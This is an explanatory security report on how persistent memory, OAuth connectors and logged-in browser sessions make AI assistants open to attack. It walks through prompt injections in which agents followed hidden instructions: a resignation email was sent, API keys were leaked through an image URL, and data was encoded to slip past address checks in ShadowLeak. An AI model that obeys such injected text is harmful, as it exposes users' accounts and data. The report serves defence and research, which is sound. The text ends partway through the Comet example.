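# Memory and connector permissions as an attack surface in AI browsers and assistants

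## What AI browsers and assistants remember and what they can reach

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini started out as chat windows that kept nothing from one conversation to the next. By late 2026 these products keep information about their users between conversations (persistent memory), read and send mail through links to outside accounts (connectors), and click and type on web pages where the user has already signed in. A browser with a built-in agent that can click and type in this way is an AI browser, but an extension can add the same ability to an ordinary browser. OpenAI now offers an extension and has retired its own AI browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

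AI browsers and assistants have to read text written by other people, some of whom are hostile. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if the user had given them. If the system is a chatbot with no memory and no access to accounts, the attacker can do little more than cause a bad answer. But an assistant with memory may store the instructions and follow them a week later, and one with connectors may carry them out in the user's mailbox.

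### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to prepare them for tomorrow's meeting with a supplier. Memory is on, the user has connected Gmail and Google Calendar, and the assistant can operate a browser. People already use assistants this way. *I connected Claude to my daily apps*, in Tom's Guide, describes a test in which Claude was asked to build a schedule for the day from unread mail, recent project notes and the calendar. Claude found two unresolved questions in Gmail, took the background from a document in Google Drive, and found a free two-hour slot for writing.

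The model fetches nothing itself. It produces text, and an application around it does the rest. When the model needs tomorrow's calendar, it writes a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. The application runs the call and adds the result to the context window, which is the body of text and images the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The model then reads everything again, with the new result at the end, and either calls another tool or answers. By the time it writes the briefing, the context window holds roughly this:

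| What is in the context | How it got there | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and descriptions of the tools | The application inserts them at the start | The vendor, or the operator of a third-party tool |
| A note that the user likes one-page briefings | Retrieval from memory | The model, in an earlier session, from whatever it was reading then |
| The request | The user types it | The user |
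| The calendar entry and its description | Calendar connector | The meeting's organiser, perhaps an outsider |
| Recent mail about the supplier, with attachments | Mail connector | Anyone who has the user's address |
| The supplier's website | Browser | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there |

Only one row in the table is certain to contain the user's own words. The browser row can also include more than the task requires. Claude's browser extension works from screenshots, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation.

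The assistant also has more tools than the task needs. Preparing for a meeting takes a few searches and some reading, but the connectors described in Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* also let Claude send, reply to and forward mail, create and delete calendar events, and share or trash files in Drive. Unless someone has switched those actions off, they stay available while the model reads the supplier's email. A mail connector by itself does all three things that the security company PromptArmor checks for in *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*: it brings in untrusted text, exposes sensitive data, and allows actions with outside effects.

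### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, trace the weakness to two limits of the models. First, nothing in the sequence's structure separates instructions from data, so a model can follow text from a web page that resembles an instruction. Second, when the sequence contains text from several sources, the model cannot reliably determine which part came from where.

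Applications insert markers to show where the user's turn starts or where a tool result ends. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model tend to give some stretches of text more weight than others. A well-written attack can overcome that tendency. A similar problem in databases has a much firmer solution. A program can send the command and the values separately, so the database never parses a value as a command. Nobody has an equivalent for a model that has to interpret requests written in free text.

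OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case very close to the meeting request. OpenAI had trained a model to search for injections that worked on Atlas, and this model planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, Atlas's agent came across the email during the task, treated it as authoritative, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used such findings to train a more resistant model, which it rolled out to all Atlas users, but it also wrote that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Atlas is no longer available, but the limitation was in the model, and the products that replaced Atlas run on models of the same kind.

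Resistance has improved a good deal. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.8 with its current safeguards in an internal test that combines known effective techniques, but it warns that new kinds of attack may fall outside the test. An attacker can also try many times, because a thousand emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt had a 0.08% chance of success and attempts were independent (they may well not be), a thousand attempts would have about a 55% chance of at least one success.

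### What lasts after the session

The assistant stops using most of what it read for the briefing when the conversation ends. The transcript may stay in the user's history, but the next conversation starts with a new context window. Persistent memory is whatever the assistant stores in one session and brings back in later ones. Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is a write function that turns the current context into a change to the store, and R is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. W takes the whole context as its input, including emails from strangers. The entries R returns are added to a later context as text, and in the systems Dash and colleagues studied, nothing verifies where an entry came from before the model uses it.

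Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, for instance that a supplier's contract runs out in March. Experience memory records what the agent did before and how it turned out, such as finding the agenda for the last meeting in a shared folder. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as a saved routine for briefings that checks the calendar, pulls the last five messages and opens the supplier's site. They consider procedural memory the most damaging place for an attacker to write, because the agent executes those steps, whereas a false fact only feeds into its reasoning.

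ChatGPT and Claude can now save memories without a user's request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the change in ChatGPT. In April 2024, saved memories relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that assembles memories from past chats, and the 2026 version relies mainly on that process. Claude saves topics during a conversation, with or without a request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can inspect the saved memories in both products. ChatGPT may also list the past chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer, though the list can be incomplete, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

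### Three ways into an account

**An OAuth connector.** OAuth is the standard by which a user lets one application use an account at another service without sharing the password. The user's part is short: click Connect, log in, grant the permissions, return to the assistant. With Gmail as the example, the full exchange usually goes like this:

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to Google with an identifier for itself, a return address, and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named set of operations, such as reading mail.
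2. The user signs in on Google's own page, so the assistant never handles the password.
3. Google shows a consent screen with the requested permissions. For Claude's Gmail connector, the screen mentions sending email.
4. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the return address with a short-lived authorization code.
5. The assistant's server passes the code to Google directly, with proof that it is the application that began the exchange. Google returns an access token and usually a refresh token.
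6. The assistant attaches the access token to every request it makes to Gmail. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.
7. The access token expires, in Google's case after about an hour. The assistant then presents the refresh token and receives a new access token, and the user sees nothing.

The user who asks for a briefing may have granted access months ago. That grant was for reading or sending mail in general, and no scope records that today's task is a briefing. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. The assistant's own settings are separate from the grant. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing an app's permission there changes when ChatGPT asks before using the access. The access remains until the user disconnects the account.

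An **MCP server** connects AI applications to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format. The application gives the list to the model and passes the model's calls back to the server. MCP and OAuth overlap a good deal, since assistants often use OAuth tokens to access MCP servers, and developers also build ChatGPT's connected apps on MCP.

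A connector's security depends on who runs the server and whose credential it uses. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* explains how a user can add a custom connector by entering a server's address, even if Anthropic has not verified the server. The server's operator writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. A connector can usually access only what the user can access in the service, but a custom connector with a shared credential can access whatever that credential allows. A user with limited permissions may therefore be directing a program with broader ones. This can create a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

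**The browser's logged-in session.** After a user signs in to a website, the site recognises the browser by a cookie and generally cannot tell whether a person or an agent is clicking. The site does not show a consent screen for the agent or use scopes to limit its access. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the agent can use sites where the user is signed in, even if the user never connected the related apps to Gemini. Leaving the Gmail connector off therefore does not, on its own, keep an agent out of a Gmail tab.

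According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* in June 2026, the browser's permission prompt for the extension could include permission to read and change all data on all websites. The extension then applied its own limits and by default asked before using each new site. Some agents use a separate browser instead. The one built into the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its browser state separate from the user's Chrome profile. The cloud browser that carries out tasks in ChatGPT's Work mode also starts separate, but according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, it saves cookies once the user has signed in to a site, so the login can outlast the task.

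### What is on by default in late 2026

Anthropic turns on Claude's memory by default for individual users on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. In most organisations created since 31 October 2026, each member also starts with it on, while in older ones members must turn it on themselves. BGR reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory was on by default everywhere except in the EU and some other European countries. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* states that connecting apps for personalisation is off by default. Once a user opts in, however, new chats start with personalisation on.

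A user or administrator normally has to take a deliberate step to connect a private account, but assistants differ in what they may then do without asking. Claude asks before it sends mail, unless the user has chosen Auto mode or the organisation lets members waive the question. ChatGPT's default setting is "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. According to the same page, ChatGPT may remember relevant information it finds in a connected app, unless the app or source restricts this, and an app may draw on the user's memories when it responds. In Claude's Personal Finance feature, once Claude has used a linked account, it is designed to save nothing from that chat to memory.

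Browser control arrived most recently. OpenAI upgraded its Chrome extension on 15 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that Chat mode can read a user's open tabs, while Work mode can also operate them. Claude in Chrome comes with all paid plans. Its newer side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", a setting in which software screens each action and stops only for those it flags. Google is still gradually releasing auto browse, in which Gemini shows the user a plan before it starts.

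Eligible ChatGPT users can now set up tasks in Work that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, without the user typing a request. Anyone who can email the user can therefore start such a task, though OpenAI says it pauses if an action needs approval.

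## Why connector tokens work like credentials and memories like cookies

The assistant that prepares the supplier briefing keeps tokens for the user's accounts and a store of memories after the conversation ends. Web security has dealt with similar things for decades. A connector token is a credential, like a password, so anyone who has it can use the access it grants. A memory resembles a cookie, the small piece of data that a website stores in a browser on one visit and receives back on the next. The comparison with cookies is looser than the nearly exact one with credentials, and the differences between memories and cookies help explain why memory is hard to protect.

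### A token works for whoever holds it

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that its holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The token is a string of characters, so anyone who copies it can use it in their own requests from another computer until it expires or is revoked.

In some respects a token is safer than a password. It covers only the scopes in the grant, it usually expires sooner, and the user can revoke it without changing anything else about the account. But two-factor authentication protects the login, and a token is used after login, so a thief with a working token normally isn't asked for a code.

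Tokens can also leak from the assistant's side, which has to store them, or from servers along the way, which may cache or log them. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker who obtains such a token can send requests that appear legitimate to the service.

A valid token contains very little information about what the user wanted. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Under OAuth, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. The grant doesn't specify the amount, the recipient, or that the user wanted a single payment. Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the permitted operation but changed the amount or the recipient, and all of them passed the scope check. In the briefing example, searching the mailbox for the supplier's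 messages and searching it for password-reset messages are both reads, so a token that allows one also allows the other.

### The Context.ai and Vercel breach

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other businesses, disclosed a break-in that had started at Context.ai, a small AI company. In June 2025 Context.ai had released a set of AI agents for writing documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Users could let the agents act in their other applications by granting access through OAuth.

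According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into the company's Amazon cloud environment in March 2026. Context.ai hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the environment. In April, partly from information provided by Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some of its users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee seems to have signed up for the consumer product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

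According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. There the attacker gained access to customers' environment variables, where developers often keep API keys and database passwords, and decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel first notified a limited group of customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It told customers to replace exposed keys, because deleting a Vercel project does not stop a leaked key from working elsewhere. It also warned that the compromise of the same Google Workspace app might affect hundreds of users in many organisations.

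Neither company mentions prompt injection. An employee tried an AI product, an intruder stole the token from the product's maker, and businesses that may never have heard of Context.ai had to replace their passwords. Closing the servers could not by itself cancel tokens the intruder had already copied, because a copied token works until it expires or someone revokes it with the service that issued it.

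Neither company explains how access through one token led to control of the whole Workspace account, and Context.ai says only that the token likely played a role. Vercel traces the incident to the compromised app, while Context.ai adds that Vercel's Workspace settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has withdrawn the consumer product, and Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026 after finishing its repairs.

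### Authentication flaws in remote MCP servers

An attacker can get a token without breaking into a server if the server can be made to issue one to the wrong party. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common that weakness is. The team used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to collect 28,715 candidate addresses. A script then sent each address the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one false match.

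Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth. The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional. The 40% figure probably overstates the danger, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one gave access to a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

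Zhou and colleagues then tested the OAuth process itself. They focused on servers with dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application register itself automatically, to avoid arranging each registration by hand. Of the 1,118 such servers, 119 remained after they removed duplicates, servers that failed to connect, servers behind corporate access controls and a few other unusable cases. They connected to these with VS Code Copilot, recorded the traffic, and used a plugin to look for nine kinds of flaw, some by reading the traffic and others by sending altered requests. The plugin raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand.

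Several of the flaws involve PKCE, which protects the short-lived authorization code that an application exchanges for a token. The application generates a secret and sends only a value derived from it when requesting the code. It must present the secret itself to redeem the code, so an attacker who steals only the code can't get a token.

| Flaw in the server | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
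| Accepts any return address from an anonymous application that registers | 114 |
| Lets the application omit PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| Shows no return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that does not match the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts an application identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from the application but omits it with the outside service | 12 |
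| Accepts an altered return address hidden in data from the outside login | 7 |
| Accepts an authorization code that someone has already used | 6 |
| Omits, or makes predictable, the random value that guards against forged logins | 3 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The rows add up to 335, ten more than the total in the paper, so one of the published counts must be wrong. The most common flaw lets an attacker register an application with their own return address. The attacker then sends the victim a link to the real server's login, and the victim signs in and approves what looks like an ordinary connection. The server sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The victim has to click the link and approve the connection, but the attack doesn't require a language model.

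These rates do not describe MCP servers in general, because Zhou and colleagues picked the 119 for their support of automatic registration, and the most common flaw is in that feature. Their search also missed servers on private networks. The flaws differ in severity. For example, a consent page that omits an address makes deception easier, but an attacker still has to carry it out. For ethical reasons, the researchers used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's, so the rates measure how many servers had flaws, not how many were exploited.

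The team's reports led to nine CVE numbers, which are identifiers in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and seven of them concern open registration. Several vendors acknowledged the reports, but neither an acknowledgement nor a CVE number means that an operator has fixed its server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists dynamic client registration as deprecated as of the July 2026 version, which discourages new use but doesn't change servers that are already running.

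### Audience restriction and token binding

**Audience restriction**, one of two technical measures that make a stolen token less useful, ties a token to the service that should accept it. An MCP client must name the server it wants to use when requesting a token, and the authorization server, if it supports the feature, records that name in the token. The MCP server must then reject any token that names a different server. If the MCP server needs data from another service, such as a calendar, it must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the one it received. This protects against what Jones and Hardt call token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one server and presents it to another that wrongly accepts it.

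Assistants especially need this protection because one assistant may connect to dozens of servers run by different people. An attacker who controls one authorization server can try to get the assistant to send it a code or token issued by a legitimate server. The July 2026 version of MCP requires clients to check the issuer's identity whenever the authorization server's response includes it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

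**Token binding** ties a token to the client that should use it. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key secret. The authorization server records the public key, or a fingerprint of it, with the token. To use the token, the client must prove that it has the private key, either by signing each request (a method called DPoP) or by authenticating when it opens the connection (mutual TLS). A thief who has copied only the token cannot use it, so it is no longer a bearer token.

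Audience restriction would probably not have helped in the Vercel case, because the intruder apparently used a Google token at Google. Token binding might have helped, depending on where Context.ai kept the private key. If the key had been on the servers the intruder entered, the intruder could have copied it along with the token. If it had been in hardware that never releases keys, the intruder could at most have used the key while still inside those servers.

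A short lifetime limits the damage a thief can do with anything they copy. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens. For applications that cannot keep a secret, such as programs on a user's own computer, it also requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token when the application uses it.

Token checks don't stop an assistant from misusing its own token. For example, an instruction in a supplier's email could make the assistant forward the user's mail to a stranger. The assistant's application sends the request with a token that Google issued for Gmail, so the audience is correct. The application also holds the private key the token is bound to. The token's scope covers sending mail, and at ten minutes old it has not expired. The request passes every check because it comes from the program that is authorized to send it.

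### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The operators also wanted the compiler to keep statistics on which language features people used, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

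The customer could change the billing file without having permission to do so. Hardy attributes this to the compiler having authority from two sources, its operators and its user, with no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. He tried adding a command that let the compiler switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. He favoured using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. To change the billing file, a customer would then have to supply a capability for it, which customers did not have.

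An assistant that forwards mail because of an instruction in an email is a deputy of this kind, since it carries out the attacker's instruction with the authority of the user's token. But *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that a traditional deputy is confused about whom it is acting for, while a language-model agent is confused about what the user intended, because it may mistake an instruction in a fetched page for the user's request.

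This difference makes Hardy's solution harder to apply. If the user asks the assistant to read the supplier's thread and send a colleague the contract, the assistant needs permission to read and send mail. An instruction injected into the thread needs the same permission, in the same session. A capability for sending one message to one colleague would help, but someone would have to work out from the user's ordinary English that the task requires it. Narrower scopes have the same problem.

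The Model Context Protocol also uses the term "confused deputy" for an attack that doesn't involve a language model. Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many AI applications to an outside service under one fixed identifier. After the user approves the proxy once, a cookie in their browser can record that consent. An attacker registers a new application with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the authorization code goes to the attacker. Proxies must therefore get the user's consent for each application that registers this way.

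### Forged requests and injected instructions

The browser is the best-known confused deputy on the web. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile site makes a visitor's browser send a request to a second site where the visitor is logged in. The browser automatically includes the second site's cookies, so that site may carry out the request as if the user had made it.

*Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), a revision of the cookie standard, traces the problem to ambient authority, meaning permission that accompanies a request automatically. The web address identifies what to act on, and the cookie provides the permission. An attacker who controls only the address can therefore rely on the browser to add the cookie.

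OAuth tokens avoid this form of the attack. A hostile page can make a browser send a request to Gmail's programming interface, but the browser has no token to attach. The assistant's application, however, attaches the token to every Gmail call that the model writes. It gives the token the same ambient character that cookies have in a browser, and a piece of text can now do what a hostile page does in CSRF:

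| Stage | Cross-site request forgery | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | The user logs in to a bank, which sets a session cookie | The user connects Gmail, and the assistant receives a token |
| Contact | The user visits a hostile page | The assistant reads a hostile email while doing a task |
| Trigger | The page makes the browser send a request to the bank | The email's text leads the model to write a tool call |
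| Authority | The browser attaches the cookie, which the attacker never sees | The application attaches the token, which the attacker never sees |
| Check | The bank finds a valid cookie and acts | Gmail finds a valid token with the right scope and acts |
| Result | The response goes to the browser, and the hostile page normally cannot read it | The response goes into the model's context, and the model may send it on |

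Web developers have good defences against CSRF. A site can put an unpredictable value, called a CSRF token, in its own forms and refuse any request without it. It can check which site a request came from. It can also mark a cookie SameSite, so the browser withholds the cookie from some or all requests that another site starts. Bingler and colleagues call the strict form of SameSite a robust defence, but they advise sites to keep using the other defences.

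These defences all depend on a forged request coming from outside the legitimate application, but an injected instruction makes the assistant's own application send the request. The hostile text came from elsewhere, but by then it is part of the model's context, and Gmail receives only the finished call. An agent working in a logged-in browser tab gets past the defences even more simply, by filling in the site's own form, which already contains the CSRF token.

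The last row of the table depends on the same-origin policy, a browser rule from 1995. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, so a bank and a recipe site have different origins. A script on the recipe site can often make the browser send a request to the bank, but it cannot read the reply unless the bank allows it. CSRF is therefore mainly useful for changing things, such as an account's email address, rather than for stealing data.

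A browser agent can remove this limit. It may read a bank page in one tab and type into a recipe site's comment box in another, since moving information between sites is much of what people want it for. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found wide differences in how the agent could handle web content. In the least restrictive, a hostile site could use a successful injection to make the agent steal content from another origin. According to the University of Washington, four of the seven gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy, and the researchers carried out a working attack on one. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

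*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes working attacks that stole data and confused one login session with another, and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It names no products because the affected vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so readers cannot tell which flaws the vendors have since fixed.

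Attackers can also use CSRF to write to an assistant's memory directly. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a forged request to the part of an AI service that saves memories, and researchers have reported this route for ChatGPT's memory. If the service does not check the request's origin or require a CSRF token, it may store the attacker's text as though the user had approved it. The usual CSRF defences work here because the request comes from a site other than the service's own.

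### Where a memory differs from a cookie

Cookies can carry credentials or store preferences. In an example from Bingler and colleagues, a server sets one cookie with a session identifier and another with the user's preferred language. The session identifier is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it may be able to take over the login. The language cookie only changes how the site serves the user. A memory that the user likes one-page briefings is much closer to the language cookie. A thief who copies it learns something about the user but gains no access, unless the memory also contains a password or another secret.

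*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also compares agent memory with cookies and suggests that every familiar kind of web attack has a counterpart in memory systems. The resemblance is real, but the protections that grew up around cookies and tokens have few counterparts in memory:

| | Cookie | Connector token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A website, through its reply to the browser | The service's authorization server, usually after the user consents | The assistant, from whatever is in its context |
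| Scope | The domain, path and connection type that the site sets | The operations in the grant, sometimes at one named service | Often any later task for which the system retrieves it |
| Expiry | A date that the site sets, or the end of the browser session | Often about an hour for an access token, much longer for a refresh token | No common rule |
| Revocation | The user or the site deletes it, or the site ends the session | The user disconnects the app, or the service cancels the grant | The user deletes the entry, though the assistant may write it again from an old chat |
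| Visibility to the user | Browser settings list it, often as a meaningless string | The account's settings show the app and its permissions but not the token | Usually readable text, often with an incomplete record of its source |
| Protection against forgery | Unguessable identifiers and signatures for the cookie, SameSite and CSRF tokens for requests | A signature, or an unguessable reference that the service looks up | No standard method |

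The rows on scope and forgery matter most for an attacker. A browser returns each cookie to the site that set it, so the damage from a recipe site's hostile cookie largely stays on that site. Memory often has no such boundary. A note that an assistant saved while reading a recipe may come back while it is working on the user's taxes, if the retrieval system ranks the note as relevant or loads everything.

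Memory can leak between people as well as between tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* describes an agent shared by a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a common playbook. Later, another scientist asks what the group has been doing, and the agent's summary reveals the first scientist's unpublished work. The leak happens without an attack because the system has no record of which knowledge is private.

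The other large difference between cookies and memories is how their content is used. A browser stores a cookie's value and returns it to the site without acting on it. The site's code then reads the value and can do only what its programmers provided for. If a language cookie contains an unknown code, the site will probably return an error or a page in English. But a model reads a memory as text that may be relevant to its work, so a sentence about how to handle invoices can affect any task that involves an invoice, including tasks nobody anticipated when the assistant saved it.

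In coding agents, little may separate memory from instructions. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies Claude Code and Codex, which keep persistent knowledge in files in the user's workspace. The agent loads these files at the start of a session and can change them. If hostile text gets into a file, the agent may read it in the next session and write more text under its influence, whereas a cookie cannot edit the browser's other cookies.

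Cookies share one of memory's weaknesses. Bingler and colleagues warn that one subdomain of a site can set a cookie for the whole site, and that a neighbouring subdomain may be unable to distinguish it from its own. The memory systems that Dash and colleagues studied have the same problem, since nothing checks an entry's origin before the model uses it. Confusion over a cookie's origin is limited to subdomains of one site, whereas a memory entry can come from anyone whose text the assistant has read.

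The comparison can also make memory look more dangerous than it is. A browser returns a cookie by fixed rules, whereas a poisoned memory affects a decision only after several uncertain steps. *MemHarmBench* (2026) separately measures whether the agent meets an injected instruction, keeps it as a rule or preference, and applies it to a later decision. An agent may save a hostile sentence and never retrieve it, or retrieve it and ignore it, so the number of poisoned entries in the store doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

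## What an injected instruction can do through connectors and logged-in sessions

An injected instruction takes fewer steps to cause harm than a poisoned memory if the assistant follows it in the same session. In 2025, researchers repeatedly used such instructions to extract private data from accounts that users had connected to ChatGPT or were logged in to through an AI browser.

### Entry, reading and exit

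Theft through a connector has three stages:

1. Entry: hostile text reaches the model's context window, for example in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation.
2. Reading: the model follows the text and calls a tool that fetches private data with the user's permission.
3. Exit: the data moves to a place the attacker can read, which security researchers call exfiltration.

The theft fails if any stage fails, but an attacker who wants to do damage rather than steal doesn't need the third stage. In OpenAI's test with Atlas, for instance, the harm was a resignation email to the user's chief executive. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

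The service that holds the data usually can't detect the attack. A Gmail search made for an attacker carries the same valid token as one made for the user, and Gmail never receives the model's context, which would show the difference. The data may then leave through a web request that doesn't involve Gmail, so Gmail's records would show only an ordinary search. Usually only the assistant's vendor can see the injected instruction, the search and the outgoing request together.

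### A poisoned document and an image link

*AgentFlayer*, from the security company Zenity, describes an attack that hid instructions in a document in tiny white text that a reader wouldn't notice. The user had to upload the document to ChatGPT, with Google Drive connected, and ask for a summary. ChatGPT instead searched the user's Drive for API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to other services, and found some.

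The attack used an image to send out the keys. ChatGPT can display a picture in its answer by giving the user's browser a web address to load it from, and any data added to the end of that address goes to the server that hosts the picture. The hidden instructions made ChatGPT add the keys there. As soon as the answer appeared, the browser requested the picture and sent the keys to the server, without a click from the user.

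OpenAI had anticipated that data could leak through image requests. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT sent its URL to a safety check, which blocked Zenity's first attempt. But the check accepted images on Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, where customers can log each file request along with the data attached to it. Zenity moved its image there and received the keys. Such a check can accept a host because it belongs to a large company, even though an attacker can be one of that company's customers.

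Zenity Labs does not report a fix for the Azure route. It also considers other connectors vulnerable, such as SharePoint and GitHub, but demonstrates the attack only on Google Drive. The attack requires an upload, which is less of an obstacle for insiders than for strangers, because an employee could plant instructions in long, ordinary-looking files that colleagues are likely to give to ChatGPT.

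### An email and a request from OpenAI's servers

*ShadowLeak*, from the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. The attack arrives by email, so the user doesn't have to handle a file. In Radware's test, the user had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. The researchers, playing the attacker, sent the user an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. The user later asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee process. The agent read the attacker's email and a genuine one from the human resources department. It took an employee's name and address from the genuine email, attached them to a web address given in the attacker's email, and opened it, which sent them to the attacker's server.

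The agent blocked the first versions of the attack, including a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address and one that presented the transfer as the user's own request. Radware then found it fairly easy to get the model to treat the task as legitimate, but harder to get the request past the restrictions on suspicious addresses. The attack became reliable when the email also had the agent encode the personal data before attaching it, because the part of the system that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but not the number of tests.

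ShadowLeak was harder to detect than Zenity's image attack, in which the user's own browser makes the final request, so a company that monitors its network has some chance of catching it. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers, where the user's employer could not see it, and nothing appeared on the user's screen. OpenAI's check on image addresses didn't help because the agent opened the address itself, and Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

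Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware doesn't explain in its account what OpenAI changed.

Radware calls this attack "zero-click", although the agent read the email only when a user's request made it do so. With ChatGPT's newer tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, an attacker doesn't have to wait for such a request.

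### An invitation in one account and emails in another

On 12 September 2025, security researcher Eito Miyamura posted a demonstration on X in which the hostile text arrived in a calendar invitation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*, the attacker needed only the victim's email address. The user had to connect Google Calendar and Gmail to ChatGPT, then ask for something that made it read the calendar, such as the day's appointments. ChatGPT then followed the instructions in the invitation and searched Gmail for sensitive messages.

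The injected text came through one connector and the private data from another, so filtering the user's mail wouldn't have stopped the attack. The user didn't have to select Gmail for the question either, because OpenAI had introduced its Google connectors in mid-August 2025 with a setting, on by default, that let ChatGPT consult connected accounts automatically. Users could turn this setting off.

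Miyamura's demonstration is less well documented than Zenity's or Radware's. Tom's Hardware reports that private emails leaked, but doesn't explain how they got out, give a success rate or mention a fix by OpenAI. It advises users to change a Google Calendar setting so that invitations appear only if they know the sender or have accepted. This filters out strangers' invitations, but not those from an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account. The weakness extends beyond ChatGPT. In August 2025, other researchers had already used an invitation to make Google's Gemini control smart-home devices and leak information.

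### A browser that is already logged in

An AI browser may not need a connector, because it can use any site where the user is logged in. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, that began with a comment on Reddit. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. The comment's instructions sat behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The user only had to open the page and click Comet's button for a summary. The agent then did the following:

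1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It began a new login to Perplexity with that address, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
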